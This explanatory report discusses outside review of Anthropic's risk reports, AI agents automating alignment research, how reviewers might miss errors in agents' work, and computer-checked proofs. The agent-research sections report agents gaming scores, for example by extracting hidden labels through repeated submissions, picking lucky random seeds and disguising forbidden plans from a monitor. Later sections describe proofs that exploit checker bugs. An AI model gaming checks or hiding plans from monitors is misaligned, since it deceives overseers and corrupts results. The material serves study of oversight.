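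Unequal scrutiny can be built into a task like this. Someone who sets out to document that an aircraft is safe looks for evidence of safety, and sees an unfinished hazard analysis as missing paperwork instead of a sign of a possible fire. A survey about abilities that "we don't expect to see" has some of the same fault, though Anthropic was much more open about its doubts than BAE was and said in the system card that it could no longer cleanly rule the capability out.

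The defence technology company QinetiQ was also supposed to act as an independent adviser on the Nimrod project. Haddon-Cave found that it signed off BAE's work without reading the reports, so its independence was no help.

### What outside review added

METR clearly examined the evidence. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the risk report, some results from monitoring for signs of accelerating research, the survey questions, and details of the follow-up. METR still had material from its review of the sabotage report, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Without this access, METR could not have criticised the survey's title and answer options, and would not have known about the missing answer.

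Anthropic still decided what METR saw. METR received summaries of the follow-up conversations and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep its internal evidence out of the public report. The two organisations had worked this way since METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged then that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not be reliable against a developer trying to game the review.

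METR also had to send its text to Anthropic before publication. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto the whole review, but it did neither. The veto still matters because a company could use one to block critical reviews, making the published ones look better than the full set. This danger was smaller here because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

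METR got closer to that in a broader exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide what confidential evidence of theirs METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report.

The review of the survey was careful but slow. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered both versions on 27 April, 52 days after it started. By then Opus 4.6 had been public for more than two months. Anthropic had also developed its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover, although readers needed an assessment of that model too.

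The rules on future reviews only partly address these problems. The Anthropic policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important for judging the risk. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the "highly capable" condition as a very high bar.

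That condition is also partly circular. The policy requires Anthropic to seek an outside opinion only after it concludes that its model can automate research, and METR found that the company had made this kind of judgment on inadequate evidence. If another weak survey led Anthropic to underestimate a model, the policy would not require anyone to check that judgment. Opus 4.6 did not meet the condition, so the policy would not have required METR's review.

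The Long-Term Benefit Trust could avoid this problem by using its power to request a review of any risk report. Anthropic granted that power two days after METR delivered its two versions, and also let the trust approve the reviewers. The trust did not use the power for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time.

When a review takes place under the policy, its terms are better than METR's were. Reviewing organisations must not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and their reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic must show them the report with almost no redactions. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, but METR's experience suggests that this is ambitious.

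The reviewer still sees a risk report late in the process. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report and send it to the board and the trust, and the reviewer receives it within a week of that. The company hopes the outside review will eventually be finished before the board and trust look at the report. Until then, a reviewer can embarrass Anthropic or persuade it to make corrections, but has no formal power to delay a release.

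Several of the problems METR criticized would have been easy to fix if it had seen the questionnaire before the staff did. In an afternoon, Anthropic could have changed the title, added an option for less than 1% and agreed a rule for follow-up. Once the 16 people had answered, and five of them had discussed their answers with the company, neither METR nor Anthropic could find out how those people would have answered a neutral question.

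## Researchers directing AI agents that do alignment research

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had outperformed two of its researchers on a problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People chose the problem and how to score it, while the agents came up with ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next.

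If AI systems come to know more than the people who train them, human feedback will contain mistakes that the systems could recognise. Researchers study this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, on a small scale by having a weak language model teach a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a project in which both were small open models. The teacher judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the student learned from its judgements, including the wrong ones.

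The agents tried to maximise a score called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the student achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, which amounted to 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked many more hours.

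Human choices also affected the agents' success. The researchers supplied the data, the two models, working versions of the older methods and a different, deliberately vague starting direction for each agent. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

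### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In two more datasets, the task was to judge whether answers to maths and coding problems were correct. On the maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the code against tests to find out whether it was correct.

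Other tricks exploited the scoring. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces, but the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. An agent could work out the right answer for a test item by changing its prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up or down. The agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting values, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next.

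Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, reports that the researchers detected the cheating entries and disqualified them. Disqualification deals only with the tricks they recognised. A better safeguard against the rest is to test the agents' methods on data for which the agents have never received a score. Unlimited submissions had in effect turned the chat test into practice material, so the score of 0.97 on it is probably too high. On the maths and coding data, the agents' best method scored 0.94 and 0.47, and even 0.47 was double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. Harder problems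 of the same kind would have been a weaker test, because the agents' shortcuts worked on those too.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, which was not the highest score. The best method may still work in production, so someone who read only the summary would draw too strong a conclusion from the failure.

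### A second project with tighter checks

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger project in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in small open models. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, so that it could not make up a justification afterwards. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing a final test for each behaviour. The agents' leading methods improved on the original models in all ten tests.

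The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the ideas covered. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. On problems like these, people may now contribute more by choosing good tests than by suggesting methods.

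A monitor searched the agents' records for cheating after each run, and Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported result. Opus 4.8 also did the research, so 39 is best treated as a minimum.

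In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created data to train a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

### How much research Claude leads

These projects are a small part of what Claude does at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it too depends partly on self-checking. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Claude collaborates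 on about 90% of the work, and that more than 30,000 agents are doing research and engineering there at any one time.

People cannot read everything that so many agents write. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week outside investigation by METR, which found that people were still in control and that AI served largely as a research assistant. METR also found signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information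 that could help other developers. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

### Mistakes without sabotage

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this kind of research could go badly wrong even if the agents never try to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which developers first confirm that today's agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Those agents then help align and test their successors, which help with the generation after that.

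At each step, people and agents combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be free of scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer starts using the model, including for the next assessment. An error at one step can therefore affect every later step.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could leave the developer with a convincing assessment that is wrong. The plan could also fail because agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, though in that last case the developer would at least know that it had failed.

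The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria but may still be easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example might be deciding how much a test of honesty in an artificial setting reveals about a model's behaviour elsewhere.

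Alignment research involves many such judgements because developers cannot directly measure what they care about. They cannot safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they rely on indirect evidence. Researchers in other sciences can correct bad judgements by trial and error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and experiments eventually forced them to abandon the idea. But a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake.

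A task that looks clearly defined can still include a question that needs human judgment. In the project by Chen and colleagues, each method had to pass a check that it had not damaged the model's general abilities, and all ten reported methods passed. But the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could have been noise, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, ten independent drops would happen about once in a thousand times. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged. Somebody still has to decide whether a ten-point loss is acceptable.

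### Why reviewers would miss the errors

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in agents' research could be harder to find than errors in human research.

One problem is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 80 of a kind that reviewers notice and 20 of a kind they miss. If training removes nine-tenths of the first kind and none of the second, 28 errors remain. The research has improved, but reviewers now catch only 8 of the 28 errors, or 29%, instead of 80%. A reviewer who assumes that her catch rate is still 80% will think she missed about two errors, when she missed 20. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could also make errors progressively harder to spot.

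Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and leave it where the model under test can see it. The model could then tell that it was being tested and behave well for that reason. Reviewers used to checking human work might not think to look at the file name.

Agents' research is also likely to be more correlated than human research, because copies of a model share the same training. The two Anthropic projects support this. Wen's agents converged on a few ideas unless people sent them in different directions, and in the later project 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature, which human researchers also read, so shared training may not be the whole explanation.

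The volume of research is another problem. Reading the 1,601 methods in the later project at 20 minutes each would take one person more than 13 working weeks. Reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more, and an assessment based on thousands of results can contain connections that nobody has noticed.

Finally, people may be unable to follow the arguments that a very capable model is safe. This is a prediction about future systems. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect agents to produce ideas that are harder to understand if developers reward them only for results.

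### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if each paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten could be invalid.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% risk that the model is scheming, so the odds that it is safe are 1 to 1. Each paper doubles those odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1%.

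Now suppose that, after all ten papers, the shared theory still has a 20% chance of being false, and that the papers say nothing about safety if it is. The risk would then return to 50%. For n papers, and a chance q that the theory is false, the overall risk is:

risk = (1 − q) / (1 + 2ⁿ) + q / 2

| Number of papers | Risk if they are independent | Risk if they share the doubtful theory |
|---|---|---|
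| 1 | 33% | 37% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | practically zero | 10% |

With ten papers, the developer would believe the model was about a hundred times safer than the evidence justified. Writing another 90 would not help, because the risk cannot fall below q / 2. An experiment that reduced the theory's chance of being false from 20% to 2% would lower the risk to about 1%. Dividing the ten papers equally between two unrelated theories, each with a 20% chance of being false, would lower it to about 3%. Agents can produce papers with little effort, so their supervisors should probably have some of them try to refute the assumptions that the other papers share.

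They first have to know what those assumptions are. Some are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others may go unnoticed until they fail. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to influence its own training. Every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

### Whether people would do better

Human research also contains undetected errors, and whole fields have held mistaken ideas for decades. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and say that both people and agents would make mistakes when assembling safety assessments. But they argue that the five problems make agents' errors harder to find, so research by agents could contain more errors after human review than equivalent research by people.

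The reply is plausible, but the paper supports it mostly with argument and reports no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in the two kinds of research. The paper also gives little weight to some advantages of agents. They can record every failed attempt, which human researchers seldom publish, and they can describe every method before seeing its results. Others can rerun their experiments without guessing how they were done.

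Whether safety research by agents reduces risk also depends on what the developer would do without it. If the developer would train the next model anyway, with less safety research, even flawed research by agents could make that model safer. The same research could increase the danger if it led the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* He argues that people can check much alignment research by experiment or by formal methods, such as computer-verified proofs. Agents could do that research very quickly, and the results could help people with the more conceptual research, where feedback is poorer. For example, better tools for examining a model's internal workings could let researchers test disputed claims about its motives.

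The two Anthropic projects support the first half of this argument. Agents made real progress when they had a score to improve, and testing on new data revealed some of the methods that did not work elsewhere. There is much less evidence for the second half. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually be used to train agents on fuzzier tasks, but the one method it has tried in production has shown no clear gain so far.

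Bowkis and colleagues explain why the step from crisp to fuzzy tasks may be difficult. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent may learn only to predict their results. A developer could also divide a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check, but some of these will still be fuzzy, and no existing method combines the answers well when the same mistake could affect several of them.

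Crisp research makes each of the ten papers more reliable, but the assessment still depends on the theory that connects them to the model's real behaviour. Carlsmith's plan therefore works only if the part that people can check helps them test such theories. That seems possible for some theories, since agents could run hundreds of experiments designed to disprove them. Testing is harder for a theory about how a model will behave once it is more capable than any model available for testing.

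### Testing the reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to study and improve review. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a body of research, and another team tries to find them with help from other agents. This would show which kinds of error escape which kinds of review. It would also measure what share of the errors reviewers catch, as with the planted commands for people who supervise coding agents.

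The catch rate for planted errors may be misleading, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones. If they find seven real errors, a team using the planted-error rate would estimate that they missed about one, when they probably missed about 16. Teams could make the test more realistic by planting mistakes that surprised earlier researchers. Extracting labels from the scoring server would be a good one to plant, at least for reviewers who haven't heard of it.

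Replaying finished projects avoids some of this problem. Researchers choose a project completed after the model's training data ends, so the model cannot know the result. They give agents and non-expert reviewers the project's early notes and code, let them continue the work, and compare their conclusion with the original team's. This tests the whole process, including how people weigh conflicting evidence. Researchers could also vary the team size or review method to see what helps.

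Testing a team on finished projects with known answers is limited because these are mostly projects where somebody could eventually check the answer. Success on them is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same team can judge whether a more capable model is scheming. The published result may also be wrong, in which case the test would penalise a team for being right.

Condensing research is a proposed safeguard for when agents produce more than people can review. An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research meant to capture the findings of hundreds of earlier ones. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, which would be scored on how well those predictions matched. People could then read a few papers closely instead of skimming hundreds.

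This score rewards faithfulness to the original research, even if that research was wrong. If a hundred papers share a false theory, a condensed version that repeats it could score very well. The condensed version might still help, because a reader is more likely to question a theory stated prominently in three papers than one buried in a hundred. But the reader would need to know which results came from the same data, model or method, so the condensed version should keep that information even if it doesn't raise the score.

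Structured deliberation could improve the final judgement. In the Delphi method, experts answer a question separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This makes a senior colleague's opinion less likely to sway the others before they have thought for themselves. Bowkis and colleagues expect such methods to help but doubt they will be enough, since the experts may all share a mistaken belief.

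The question a panel is asked could matter as much as the procedure it follows. A panel asked to estimate the risk just after reading ten reassuring papers may simply agree on a low number. Its members could instead start by separately listing what would have to be false for all ten papers to be wrong. Agents could then test the items that appeared on several lists, and people could look hardest at any that appeared on only one.

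## Proofs checked by computer

Reviewers of alignment research have to follow an argument before they can judge it, but reviewers of a mathematical proof can avoid this if its author writes it in a language that a computer can check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released such a proof that he had found with Claude. It proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

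Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, but no readable version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-generated draft of a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at ten minutes a page would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

Alpöge could not vouch for every step himself. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". Yet the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

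### Why a persuasive proof is not enough

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five problems in combinatorial optimisation, their own field, with a paper or two as background. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Its proofs for the three easier problems were nearly correct, and one of its results refuted what the researchers had expected. It failed on the other two, but its faulty arguments looked plausible until the researchers checked them in detail.

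Models are much better at mathematics now, but they still make mistakes. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog about formalising mathematics, OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had been checked in Lean. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in an otherwise excellent paper.

Length makes such slips more dangerous. The theorems Alpöge released depend on 1,484,729 separate definitions and results. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of hiding an error, the chance of at least one error would be:

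1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,484,729 ≈ 77%

Human referees had struggled with much shorter proofs. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up "99% sure". Thomas Hales, who co-wrote the proof, then set out to have a computer check it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that this took about 20 person-years. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so the labour that once made formal proofs rare is no longer much of an obstacle.

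### A small program to trust

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a longer proof uses this function, a small program called the kernel checks that the input is a proof of A and treats the output as a proof of B. The kernel checks every step this way, from the axioms to the final theorem, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

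The rest of Lean, which is much larger, fills in details and helps people or AI models construct proofs. The kernel checks whatever it produces, so users need to trust only "the small kernel", as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, tells them. The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on whether the proof's author was careful or honest. The kernel also applies the same rules to the millionth step as to the first, and hopeful questions cannot sway it as Allan Brooks's questions swayed ChatGPT.

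Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers whether using one computer to check another's work is circular. It answers that the two work very differently, because AI models are statistical and the kernel follows fixed logical rules. Claude and a second language model may misread an argument in the same way, but the kernel probably could not, since it does not interpret prose.

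### How people verified the Riemann proof

The Xena Project post lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Could it be exploiting a flaw in Lean?

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line and was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted it to suit their argument. The statement is that if the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero at a point s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

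The exclusion of 1 shows how carefully a formal statement must be written. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an artificial value there. Excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

A name can mean something different in someone else's code, and Alpöge's proof filled 175,187 files. Members of the Lean community therefore put the theorem's statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved matched that statement exactly.

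Lean code can compile even when a proof has gaps. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add a convenient assumption as an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The official kernel accepted every file. So did nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language, which took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

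Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated these checks at the University of Waterloo with the same result. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that version too, and six kernels accepted it. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis, but Rubinstein and Sutherland also confirmed the proof of its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions.

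Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, so a Claude model was helping to check Claude's proof. This would be a serious weakness if readers had only the model's report, but Rubinstein published the scripts, Sutherland published the exported proof, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves. Because strangers can repeat the checks in an afternoon, the results depend much less on who ran them first.

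Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it with help from several AI models. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen of the necessary steps without proof.

### True statements with the wrong meaning

A kernel cannot detect that a correct proof is about the wrong statement. Consider this attempt to write Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

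```
def Goldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - p - q = 0
```

In words, for every even n above 2 there are primes p and q such that n − p − q = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, this means that n is the sum of p and q, but ℕ, Lean's type for natural numbers, has no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero. For n = 100, the primes p = 101 and q = 2 satisfy the condition, because Lean computes 100 − 101 as 0 and then 0 − 2 as 0. The statement therefore means only that two primes add up to at least n, which is obvious because there are infinitely many primes. Every sound kernel would accept a proof of it. Writing n = p + q would fix the mistake.

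The Xena Project post gives an example of the opposite mistake. It states Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody can prove this version in a sound system. An author who makes a statement too strong will probably find out when the proof fails, but a statement that is too weak may just be easier to prove.

A claim about a proof can be misleading even when the code contains no error. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its October results, but the post says that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is a corollary in the paper. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen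 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

Some statements take far longer to check than the Riemann hypothesis. The formal classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena Project post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is the proof itself. This makes sense for many mistakes, because a wrongly defined group would probably make the classification false and so impossible to prove. The proof is less reassuring about mistakes that make the theorem too weak.

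### Flaws in the checker

A false statement has no valid proof, so an AI that searches hard enough for one may find a bug in the kernel instead. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel omitted a check on one unusual kind of definition, and the proof hid an invalid expression in a definition of that kind. The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug that had already been fixed.

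Two checkers with unrelated bugs would rarely accept the same faulty proof by accident. But the Collatz proof triggered both bugs, and a model that keeps trying until both checkers accept its work is searching for such a proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers him. A specialised OpenAI model had found further bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. But these bugs came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second kernel would catch a false proof in practice.

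Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that the kernel is logically consistent if set theory is. De Moura (2026) cautions in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler used to build con-leche could still introduce errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language and proved that the translation follows the same method.

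A sound kernel does not help if the screen misreports its result. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a text-handling bug to make Lean 4.33.1 display check marks beside a nonsensical proof. Alpöge's proof used the same version of Lean, but its verifiers exported the raw proof to a file that could not run code and gave that file to several separate checkers instead of relying on the display.

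### What a correct theorem means in practice

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Lean had checked the proofs, but organisations adopting lattice codes needed to know whether the codes were still safe.

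The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means that its number of steps grows no faster than 2 raised to a fixed power of log n, where n is the size of the problem. For n = 256, the base-2 logarithm is 8. If the power were 2, the bound would be 2⁶⁴ steps, which is enormous but conceivable. If it were 3, the bound would be 2⁵¹², far beyond any computer. Both algorithms would be quasi-polynomial, so the label alone does not show whether an attack is practical. (These powers are only illustrations.)

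Someone also has to compare the mathematical problems in the theorem with those that the codes in use rely on, and estimate what a quantum computer would need. An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, did this in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards built on lattices. It also expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to codes designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

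The panel did not have to look for small errors in the proof, such as a wrong sign. But Lean could not have checked the panel's expert forecast that the attack will improve.

### Writing down what software should do

Programmers can prove things about software in much the same way, once they have a precise statement of what the program should do, called a specification. Con-leche has an unusually clear one because it is a proof checker, and a proof checker should never accept a contradiction. For most programs, the rules are scattered through the code or exist only in the programmers' heads.

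Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. It found eight when it had to infer from the code which rule the program should follow, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. The experiment probably overstates the benefit of writing specifications in advance, because the researchers already knew which rule each program broke, so supplying it also hinted at where to look.

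Amazon Web Services uses formal proof for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's engineers write a model of the software in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then run the model and the real code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs apply to the model, so confidence in the real code depends partly on how well the tests cover it.

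A specification is much harder to write for an AI agent. The rule "Never delete a branch on the shared server" is precise enough to check, but it would block a user who wanted to delete one. "Delete only what the user meant" is closer to the real goal, but nobody knows how to write it in Lean. Developers can prove that the software around an agent, such as the program that carries out its commands, follows the first rule, but someone will still need to ask the user which branches she meant.
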